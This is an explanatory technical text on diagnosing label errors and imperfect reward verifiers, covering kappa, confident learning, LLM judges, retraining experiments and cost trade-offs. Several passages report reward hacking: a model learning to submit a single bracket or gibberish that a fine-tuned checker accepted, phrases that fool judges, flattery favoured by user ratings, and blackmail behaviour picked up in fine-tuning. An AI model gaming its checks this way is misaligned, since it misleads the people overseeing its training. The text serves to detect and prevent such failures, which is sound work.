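To measure label inconsistency, two annotators label the same items without seeing each other's answers. Their rate of agreement can be misleading, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

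κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept using the labels in the same proportions but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose half the photographs in a set show cats and half show dogs, and each annotator errs at random on 10% of them. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.32/0.5, or 0.64. In general, if both err at rate η on balanced two-class items, kappa simplifies to

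κ = (1 − 2η)²

Multiplying the number of noisy labels by kappa gives the equivalent number of clean ones, so at a kappa of 0.64, 100,000 noisy labels are equivalent to about 64,000 clean ones. That loss is unlikely to explain a large shortfall in performance when labels are plentiful.

The shortcut works only for balanced classes. If 95% of the photographs show dogs, the same two annotators still agree 82% of the time, but chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25. A low kappa on a rare category does not by itself mean that the annotators were careless. The estimate is also rough for small samples. With 200 balanced items and 82% agreement, kappa could plausibly be from 0.53 to 0.75, which corresponds to error rates from 14% down to 7%.

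Kappa cannot reveal a bias that annotators share. If 5% of the photographs show cats at night, and both annotators label those cats as dogs but get everything else right, they agree perfectly and kappa is 1, although 5% of the labels are wrong. To find such errors, the team needs an expert to label a sample without seeing the existing labels.

### How confident learning finds suspect labels

Confident learning searches a whole dataset for labels that contradict a trained model's predictions. Northcutt and colleagues used it to find errors in well-known test sets.

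The program splits the data into parts, often five. It trains a model on four parts and uses it to predict the labels of the fifth, then repeats this until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. It then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the models gave that class on items carrying its label. An item counts as a confident example of a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If an item reaches more than one threshold, the program picks the class with the highest probability.

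Suppose the thresholds are 80% for cats and 70% for dogs.

| Photograph | Recorded label | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | 95% | 5% | Label supported |
| B | Cat | 20% | 80% | Suspect, probably a dog |
| C | Dog | 60% | 40% | Not counted |
| D | Dog | 85% | 15% | Suspect, probably a cat |

The model rates photograph C as more likely to show a cat, but its 60% probability is below the threshold for cats, so the program does not treat the label as suspect. Setting a separate threshold for each class also accounts for a model being generally less confident about dogs than about cats.

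The program then estimates how many labels are wrong. Suppose 500 photographs have the label "cat", and the program confidently classifies 380 as cats and 20 as dogs but can't confidently classify the other 100. Of the 400 it classified, 5% appear to be dogs. Assuming the same proportion among the rest, it estimates that about 25 of the 500 labels are wrong.

Checking where a model disagrees with the recorded labels works well when errors are scattered, because a model trained on mostly correct labels will contradict the wrong ones, but it misses errors the model has learned. The best classifier on RVL-CDIP disagrees with only 1.2% of the recorded labels, so checking its disagreements would catch at most about one in nine of the wrong ones. Larson and Leach also found a near-duplicate in the training data for 35.2% of test pages. If both copies have the same wrong label, a model can repeat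 the error on the test page without having trained on that exact page.

Confident learning can even recommend the wrong correction. If annotators label 70% of night-time cats as dogs, the model will give night-time cats about a 70% probability of being dogs. With the thresholds above, the program could then mark the correctly labelled night-time cats as suspect and leave the mislabelled ones unmarked.

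### Language models as label checkers

A language model that did not learn from the dataset may avoid this problem, and it can check written answers as well as categories. But a label is not necessarily wrong because the model disagrees with it. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language-model judge disagreed with human annotators on 13.6% of 7,838 texts. The most common disagreement was that the model called a text hateful when the annotators had not. This suggests that the model applied a broader definition of hate, so accepting all its changes would replace one labelling rule with another.

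False alarms matter most when wrong labels are rare. *Adjudicator* (2025) tested detectors on 1,000 items with product-category labels, half of which were wrong. A single language model found 38% of the errors, and 66% of the labels it flagged were wrong. A council of models found 45% of the errors, and 85% of the labels it flagged were wrong. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) had GPT-5 mini judge answers to factual questions. People had marked about 47% of these answers incorrect. The model missed 0.46% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased.

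If these detectors kept the same error rates on a dataset where only 5% of the labels were wrong, most of their flags would be false alarms.

| Detector | Flags that were correct in the test | Flags that would be correct with 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, *Adjudicator* | 66% | 9% |
| Council of models, *Adjudicator* | 85% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | 91% | 38% |

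The single model would do little better than picking labels at random, since 5% of randomly picked labels would be wrong anyway. GPT-5 mini would still be very useful for deciding what people should review. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag about 1,300, including nearly all of the 500 wrong ones. Deleting everything it flagged would also remove about 800 correct answers, many of them hedged, and might teach a model trained on the rest to sound too certain. Its real false-alarm rate may also be higher than 8.5%, because that figure excludes 147 answers it first marked wrong and then accepted on a second look.

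Other detectors do much better on narrow tasks. When *Adjudicator* gave its models a knowledge graph, a structured map of how the categories relate, they found 98% of the errors with almost no false alarms. But the graph suited this test because most of the errors put an item in an unrelated category. The models caught all 485 of those, but only 3 of the 15 that confused a category with its parent or child. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined several judges to check labels for products in online shops. Together they found 95.2% of the bad labels, and 98.0% of their flags were correct.

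Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, three judges from different model families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family given three different prompts. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine frontier models provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. A test that uses another model as the answer key can miss these shared mistakes. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), for example, checked its flags on language benchmarks against GPT-4o's answers.

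*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models more cautiously, to flag the items most likely to contain errors for people to judge. Its annotators checked items from two collections of English sentences and logical formulas and found that about 42% of those they checked were wrong. At that rate, even a mediocre detector saves time, and a false alarm only means that someone looks again at a correct item.

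### Correcting a sample and retraining

None of these tests proves that the labels caused the shortfall. To prove that, a team has to correct some labels, retrain the model and measure the difference. It should choose the examples at random, because correcting only the ones a detector flagged would leave the errors the detector missed.

A fair comparison trains every model on the same examples. Suppose a team corrects 5,000 of its 100,000 labels. It can train one model on those 5,000 examples with their original labels and another with the corrected labels, using the same compute. It can then repeat both runs with four times the compute and score all four models on trusted labels.

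| | Original compute | Four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 80% | 82% |
| Corrected labels | 86% | 91% |

In this example, correcting the labels adds 6 points. Extra compute adds only 2 points with the original labels, but 5 with the corrected ones. A team that had only tried adding compute with the original labels would have concluded that compute hardly mattered.

A small sample can exaggerate the value of correction, because random errors partly average out over the full dataset. To check, the team can repeat the comparison with 1,250 of the corrected examples. If the gap between original and corrected labels is much smaller with 5,000 examples than with 1,250, the errors are probably random, and training on the full dataset may already offset most of their effect. If the gap stays the same or grows, the errors are probably systematic. Zhu and Kang's experiment with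 600 corrected database questions did not include this check.

Small differences in accuracy can also arise by chance. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 items, and on 100 of them one model is right and the other is wrong. An accuracy gap of less than about 2 percentage points is then within the range expected from chance, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

The intervention should change one thing at a time. When Larson and Leach fixed all the faults they had found in RVL-CDIP, the 13 models they retrained became 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate. That is far more than the average gain from using a large version of a model, but it cannot be attributed to the labels alone, because they also dealt with duplicates, removed identification codes that gave away the category, and controlled how programs extracted the text. Removing the codes alone lowered one leading model's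 accuracy by 11 points, so correcting the labels may have raised accuracy by more than the net gain.

Deleting suspect examples is a weaker test than correcting them, because the data may still be at fault even if deletion changes nothing. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied behaviours that a Gemini model had picked up from fine-tuning on another model's responses, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed these behaviours, but deleting the prompts and their responses did not, presumably because the remaining responses taught the same behaviours.

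### Watching a reward during training

For a model trained on rewards, the team needs a trusted estimate of the true reward at regular intervals. Experts or a much better checker can grade the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts held out from training, and the team can then plot those grades beside the proxy reward.

If both rewards are rising, more training is still helping. If the proxy rises while the true reward falls, more compute would make the model worse. If the true reward has stopped rising, the cause is ambiguous. When the proxy is close to its maximum, the verifier is accepting nearly everything and provides little further training signal. Egashira and colleagues saw this with the verifier that accepted answers within 10% of the correct value. Its false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled. If the proxy has levelled off well below its maximum,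 the model may be too weak for the remaining problems, or the verifier may be rejecting correct answers.

These checks have to continue throughout training, because the proxy reward can diverge from the true reward partway through. In studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, this happened at about step 250 in a logic task and step 450 with a language-model judge. In another study, a model was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps, while the proxy kept rising.

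The verifier's error rates also need to be measured on the model's current outputs, because the rates can change as the model learns. The simplest way is to grade a sample of accepted outputs and a separate sample of rejected ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of outputs, and an expert finds that 20 of 100 accepted outputs are wrong and 5 of 100 rejected ones are correct. Out of 1,000 outputs, the verifier would accept 120 wrong ones and reject 380, so its false positive rate is 120/500, or 24%. It would accept 480 correct ones and reject 20, so its false negative rate is 20/500, or 4%. Youden's J is therefore 0.72.

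If the false positive rate is much higher when the expert repeats this later, the model may have learned to produce a trigger. But a stronger model's mistakes can also be harder to spot, so the expert should check whether the wrong answers that passed have a word, format or method in common. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this kind, in which researchers rephrased a trained model's responses without changing their content. The rephrased responses lost 43% of the reward gained in training, so much of that gain had come from wording.

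A small check before training can help a team choose a verifier. For *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025), researchers checked by hand 100 judgements of mathematics answers from each of three models. Gemma-2-27b wrongly accepted 15 answers, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly accepted 4. Every mistake involved units. The researchers chose Gemini despite its higher cost. They could also have stated the required units in the question, since a recurring mistake with one cause is often easy to fix at its source.

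To correct false negatives, a team can send rejected answers to a second checker and restore the reward for those that are correct. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, this raised the trained model's average score from 51.82 to 54.46. If the model and problems stay the same, a gain like this shows that wrong rejections were part of what had held the model back.

### Random and format rewards as baselines

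Shao and colleagues found that random rewards can raise a model's accuracy nearly as much as correct ones, so a rising test score does not show that the model learned from the content of the reward. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend two baseline runs, one with random rewards and one that rewards any answer in the requested format. They also recommend using more than one model family and testing on problems newer than the models.

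The real reward's margin over both baselines is more informative than its total gain. Suppose training with a verifier adds 12 points, a format reward adds 9 and a random reward adds 8. Most of the gain was possible without knowing which answers were correct. Replacing the verifier with a perfect one might still help, but the 12-point gain is not evidence that the current one works well. If the verifier adds 12 points and each baseline adds 1, the model is clearly learning from the verifier's verdicts.

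Each baseline takes as much compute as the run it is compared with, so most teams will need to use a smaller model or a shorter run. Results with random rewards also vary a lot by chance, so a single run could greatly understate or overstate how much the verifier helps.

### Which pressure spreads a trait?

These checks may reveal that a bad habit is spreading without showing which part of training encourages it. In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a method for measuring each pressure on a trait. It is meant to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits, so that developers can change the cause instead of suppressing the behaviour afterwards. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

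When a model's reward is the sum of several scores, the total alone does not show which score a developer should change, so it is useful to examine each one separately. Suppose the scores are for correctness, users' ratings and brevity. Compared with other answers to the same prompts, flattering answers score 0.05 lower on correctness, 0.15 higher on users' ratings and 0.02 lower on brevity. Their total reward is 0.08 higher, so training favours flattery. Without the ratings, their total would be 0.07 lower, and training would discourage flattery.

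This comparison has two weaknesses. Flattering answers may also be more detailed, for example, and users may be rewarding the detail instead. Habits can also spread to outputs that the reward never applied to, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did. The strongest evidence would again come from an intervention, in which the team removes the suspected pressure, retrains, and checks whether the trait still spreads.

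### From symptom to test

In the table, "error" and "true reward" refer to measurements on trusted labels or grades.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Error keeps falling as the model grows | Too few parameters or too little compute | Predict the error of a larger model, then train it |
| Error falls with more data, and kappa is low | Random label errors, or too little data | Correct a sample and see whether the gain shrinks as the sample grows |
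| Error has levelled off only on certain kinds of input | Systematic label errors | Have an expert relabel those inputs from scratch, then retrain |
| Error has levelled off on every kind of input | Missing information, a training fault or a labelling rule that is wrong throughout | Improve the input, retune the training and check the labelling rule, one at a time |
| Accuracy on recorded labels exceeds the share of labels that are correct | The model has learned the label errors, or the test contains near-duplicates of training examples | Remove near-duplicates and score the model on corrected labels |
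| Proxy reward rises while true reward falls | Exploitable false positives or overoptimization | Grade accepted outputs from early and late in training |
| True reward is flat and proxy reward is near its maximum | False positives have used up the learning signal | Switch to a stricter verifier and see whether learning resumes |
| Both rewards are flat, well below the maximum | False negatives, or a model too weak for the remaining problems | Regrade rejected outputs, and try more compute if they are mostly wrong |
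| Random or format rewards help almost as much as the real one | Training is strengthening existing habits, or the test has leaked | Repeat with several random seeds, another model family and newer problems |
| One trait spreads although nobody asked for it | One part of the reward, or reused outputs, favours it | Compare rewards with and without the trait, then retrain without the suspected cause |

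## When does repairing labels or rewards beat buying compute?

Repairing a fault also tests whether it was causing the poor performance. If accuracy barely changes with the same model and the same amount of training, the fault was real but unimportant. Zhang's weak Python tests were a fault of this kind. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false positives. But training on the weak tests had left models only 0.2 points behind on new tasks, so repairing them could improve results very little.

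### What label repairs gain and cost

In Zhu and Kang's experiment, correcting 600 database questions raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. If each correction took half an hour at $60 an hour, all 600 would cost $18,000, or roughly $1,500 to $3,200 per point. Anyone training another model on those questions could reuse the corrections for free.

The person who verified each correction disagreed with the person who proposed it only twice, so having a third person settle disputes added little work. But the verifier saw the proposed correction, and people often accept a plausible answer they are shown. If two annotators worked separately and each made random errors on 20% of two-class items, they would disagree on 32% of the items. Sending those items to a third such annotator would cut the error rate from 20% to 10.4% and require an average of 2.32 labels per item.

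Dropping suspect items is much cheaper. Suppose 20% of 100,000 labels are flipped at random, and a detector finds half of the wrong ones, with half of its flags correct. Confident learning did roughly this well on images with planted random errors in an August 2026 preprint. Dropping the 20,000 flagged items leaves 80,000, of which 12.5% are wrong. By the earlier rule of thumb, these are worth 45,000 clean labels, compared with 36,000 for the original set. The true gain is probably smaller, because detectors tend to flag hard items, and the model needs correctly labeled examples of those.

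Noise-robust losses, such as the corrected loss described earlier, add almost no compute. But they add no evidence, so the same 100,000 labels would still be only as useful as about 36,000 clean ones. They can also do harm if the errors are systematic, as Dr.DPO did when the wrong preferences favoured shorter responses.

### Cleaning against larger text classifiers

The same August 2026 preprint compared cleaning data with using a larger model. It tested three classifiers on five collections of text, from customer-service requests to Yelp reviews. The simplest was a linear classifier that counts words and word pairs, and the other two were pretrained transformers, DistilBERT and the larger RoBERTa. Confident learning flagged between 0% and 54.7% of the labels in each collection, and the experiment either removed the flagged items or replaced their labels.

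It priced a new label at $0.0003 from a language model, $0.10 from a crowd worker, $0.40 from a professional annotator and $2.00 from an expert. Relabelling the 16,941 flagged Yelp reviews would therefore cost about $5, $1,700, $6,800 or $34,000. Removing them cost nothing beyond computing time. With all of them removed, the linear classifier's macro F1 (a score that gives every class equal weight) rose from 54.4% to 80.3%, and RoBERTa's rose from 63.1% to 74.6%. On these figures, the simplest classifier, using five cents' worth of computing, scored higher than every transformer at any level of spending on labels.

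That conclusion is unreliable because the experiment removed the flagged reviews from the test data as well as the training data. The detector was a linear classifier, so it flagged reviews that a linear classifier gets wrong. If the score is close to accuracy, the linear classifier was right on about 27,200 of the 50,000 reviews before the deletion. Deleting 16,941 reviews that it got wrong would leave it right on about 27,200 of 33,059, or 82%, even if it had learned nothing new. The easier test could therefore explain the whole reported gain.

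The relabelling results have a similar problem, because nobody bought any labels at the four prices. The program used the detector's suggestions instead. On CLINC150, a collection of requests in 150 categories, using them lowered RoBERTa's score from 97.9% to 95.1%, probably because the suggestions came from a weaker classifier. Many of the flagged Yelp labels may have been correct. The flags were most common on two-star and four-star reviews, where the suggested rating often differed from the label by only one star.

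The comparisons made before any cleaning are more trustworthy because all three classifiers used the same labels. RoBERTa beat the linear classifier by 8.7 points on Yelp and by 8.6 on CLINC150, where training it cost about a dollar. The preprint is therefore decent evidence that a better model can be good value, but it can't show whether cleaning is better value. Showing that would require a hand-checked test set that the cleaning did not alter.

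### What better verifiers gain

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sent answers that a rule-based checker had rejected to a second checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This made each training step take about 6% longer and raised the average scores of two trained models by 2.6 and 2.8 points.

| Test | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B | Gain, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
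| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the HardVerify-Math test, which Xu and colleagues built from questions on which the rule-based checker had rejected correct answers. They also chose training questions with this problem, so a typical dataset would probably benefit less. However, the rule-based checker graded the other three tests, which may favour models trained to write answers it can parse.

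The 6% also doesn't include building the second verifier, which was trained on 159,000 examples labelled with the help of larger models. Having this verifier reason before each verdict raised training time from 18.7 to 53.7 hours, with about the same results.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar hybrid, with an off-the-shelf reasoning model as the second checker. The hybrid raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and added 25.7% to training time. The gap did not close as training went on, so the rule-based checker's errors did more than slow learning. On general science questions, where the rule-based checker accepted only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid raised the score by 3.6 points.

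A much more accurate verifier can produce an even smaller gain. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers on answers from many language models and report accuracy above 95% on their test sets. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward instead of a far less accurate rule-based checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Why offline accuracy predicts so little

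This is partly because many of the errors a better verifier removes did little harm. Suppose a checker accepts no wrong answers, and an upgrade raises the share of correct answers it accepts from 86% to 95%, which raises Youden's J by the same amount. If the errors were random, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that training would be about a tenth faster and reach the same final result. If the errors were systematic, the model may already have learned to avoid them by writing its answers in a format the checker accepts.

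Offline accuracy is also a poor guide to errors that start out rare but that a model can learn to trigger. Huang and colleagues ran into such errors when they fine-tuned their second checker. On answers the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62% and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But the model trained with the fine-tuned checker reached only 55.6, less than the model trained with the original version. After about 450 training steps, its reward surged while its grades from GPT-4o fell. The model had learned to submit a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted.

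Attacking a verifier before using it in training can reveal this kind of weakness. When Huang and colleagues added misleading openings to wrong answers, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 35% of them, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. A version of xVerify that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning accepted 0.2%. In training, the rewards from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

Attacks are not a perfect guide either. Many of them fooled the checker even before fine-tuning, yet the model trained with it never exploited them. Perhaps that model was too weak to find them, and a stronger one might exploit them.

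Accuracy does help rule out very poor verifiers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Hardened graders and corrected gradients

Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders for a set of agent tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. In another study, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, or 40 cents each. That is cheap, but both studies audited tasks and did not train models on them, so they do not show how much the repairs would improve a trained model.

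In one study's training runs, fine-tuning judges on phrases known to fool them cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found phrases that made the fine-tuned judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on some training steps. When they used it on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

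Gradient corrections leave the verifier alone and adjust how strongly the model learns from its verdicts. If r is the verifier's reward and FPR its false positive rate, one correction replaces r with

(r − FPR)/J

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, J is 0.6. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. The average reward is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1, for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect verifier. The adjusted rewards vary more as J shrinks, so the training signal gets noisier.

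The correction has to come after GRPO compares the answers in a group, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it exactly. Another version needs only the false negative rate, which a team can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, and up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models.

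These corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer key breaks that assumption by rewarding the same mistake every time. In the example above, the mistake would always count as 1.5 and the correct answer as −0.17, so the correction would still rank the mistake higher. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true noise rates for labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, and it still failed to restore the lost accuracy. On the database questions, it left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected examples.

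### How to spend $10,000 on a noisy dataset

Suppose a team has 100,000 photographs of cats and dogs in equal numbers, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. New photographs are free. An ordinary label costs $0.10 and has the same 20% error rate, while an expert label costs $0.40 and is always right. Training the current model costs $625, so $10,000 would pay for training a model with sixteen times as many parameters.

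Assume also that the model's true error is 12%. Of this, 2 points are unavoidable, 4 come from the model's limited size and 6 come from limited evidence in the labels. The size part halves each time the model quadruples in size. The evidence part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clean labels the data is worth. The suspect photographs come from the detector described earlier, which finds half of the label errors. Half of the photographs it flags are actually mislabeled.

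| Purchase | Cost | Clean labels the data is worth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 36,000 | 12.0% |
| Drop 20,000 suspect photographs | $0 | 45,000 | 11.4% |
| Expert labels for 25,000 random photographs | $10,000 | 49,000 | 11.1% |
| Second ordinary labels for 75,800 photographs, with a third to break ties | $10,000 | 56,000 | 10.8% |
| Expert labels for 20,000 suspect photographs | $8,000 | 64,000 | 10.5% |
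| Ordinary labels for 100,000 new photographs | $10,000 | 72,000 | 10.2% |
| A model sixteen times as large | $10,000 | 36,000 | 9.0% |

The larger model gains more here, but only because limited size had lowered performance by 4 points. If it had lowered performance by 1 point, the larger model would gain 0.75 points and the new ordinary labels would gain 1.8.

Relabelling suspect photographs beats buying new ordinary labels if an expert label costs less than about 3.9 times the price of an ordinary one. If new photographs were unavailable, relabelling would be the best way to improve the data. If a language model could match the expert at $0.0003 a label, relabelling all 100,000 photographs would cost $30 and cut the error to 9.6%, leaving nearly the whole budget for a larger model.

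Now suppose the same number of labels are wrong, but the errors are systematic. A quarter of the photographs show cats at night, annotators label 80% of those "dog", and they get everything else right. For simplicity, no dogs appear at night. The classifier that best fits these labels calls all 25,000 night-time cats "dog", which is 25 percentage points of error.

None of the purchases in the table fixes this. New ordinary labels repeat the mistake, and a larger model learns it more exactly. A majority vote of three ordinary labels would raise the share of night-time cats labelled "dog" from 80% to 90%. Expert labels for 25,000 random photographs would correct only a quarter of the errors, leaving 60% of night-time cats labelled "dog", still a majority. The detector would help little because it would probably flag the correctly labelled night-time cats.

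The team should instead spend $200 on having an expert label 500 random photographs without seeing the existing labels. About 100 of the existing labels would be wrong, all of them on night-time photographs of cats. Relabelling every photograph taken at night would then cost $10,000 and remove the 25 points. Relabelling just over 9,375 of them, for about $3,750, would be enough to make "cat" the more common label, though the model would be less sure of it. This would leave about $6,000 for compute after paying for the diagnosis.

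### When compute is the better purchase

Buying compute is better than repairing labels when error on trusted labels is still falling as the model grows, including on the kinds of input where labels are most often wrong. It is also a good choice when the labels are already nearly clean. On CLINC150, the detector flagged only 3.7% of the labels. Removing the flagged items from the test set raised RoBERTa's score by 0.3 points, whereas switching from the linear classifier to RoBERTa had raised the score by 8.6 points.

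In reinforcement learning, whether repairing rewards beats buying compute depends on how far training has progressed. Suppose performance follows the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, with B = 2 and a total possible gain of 20 points. Once the model has made half of that gain, 25.7% more training adds about 2.2 points, almost the same as Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier added for the same extra time. Once it has made 90% of the gain, 25.7% more training adds only about 0.7 points. Early in training, a team whose verifier errors only slow learning can train for longer instead of repairing the verifier. If the model has found an exploit, more training makes the problem worse, so the team has to repair the reward first.

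Checking every label costs more as the dataset grows. At $0.10 each, having people check 100 million labelled images would cost $10 million, and training a larger model on them might cost less. If the errors are random, a model can usually learn well from a dataset that large despite them. Checking a random sample for systematic errors is still worthwhile, because the cost of the sample does not grow with the dataset.

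A larger model also costs more to run, while correcting labels doesn't raise the running cost. If the current model costs $1,000 a month to run, one sixteen times as large might cost about $16,000. The extra $15,000 would exceed the $10,000 budget in the first month. The larger model therefore makes more sense for a system that answers few questions or one whose mistakes are expensive.
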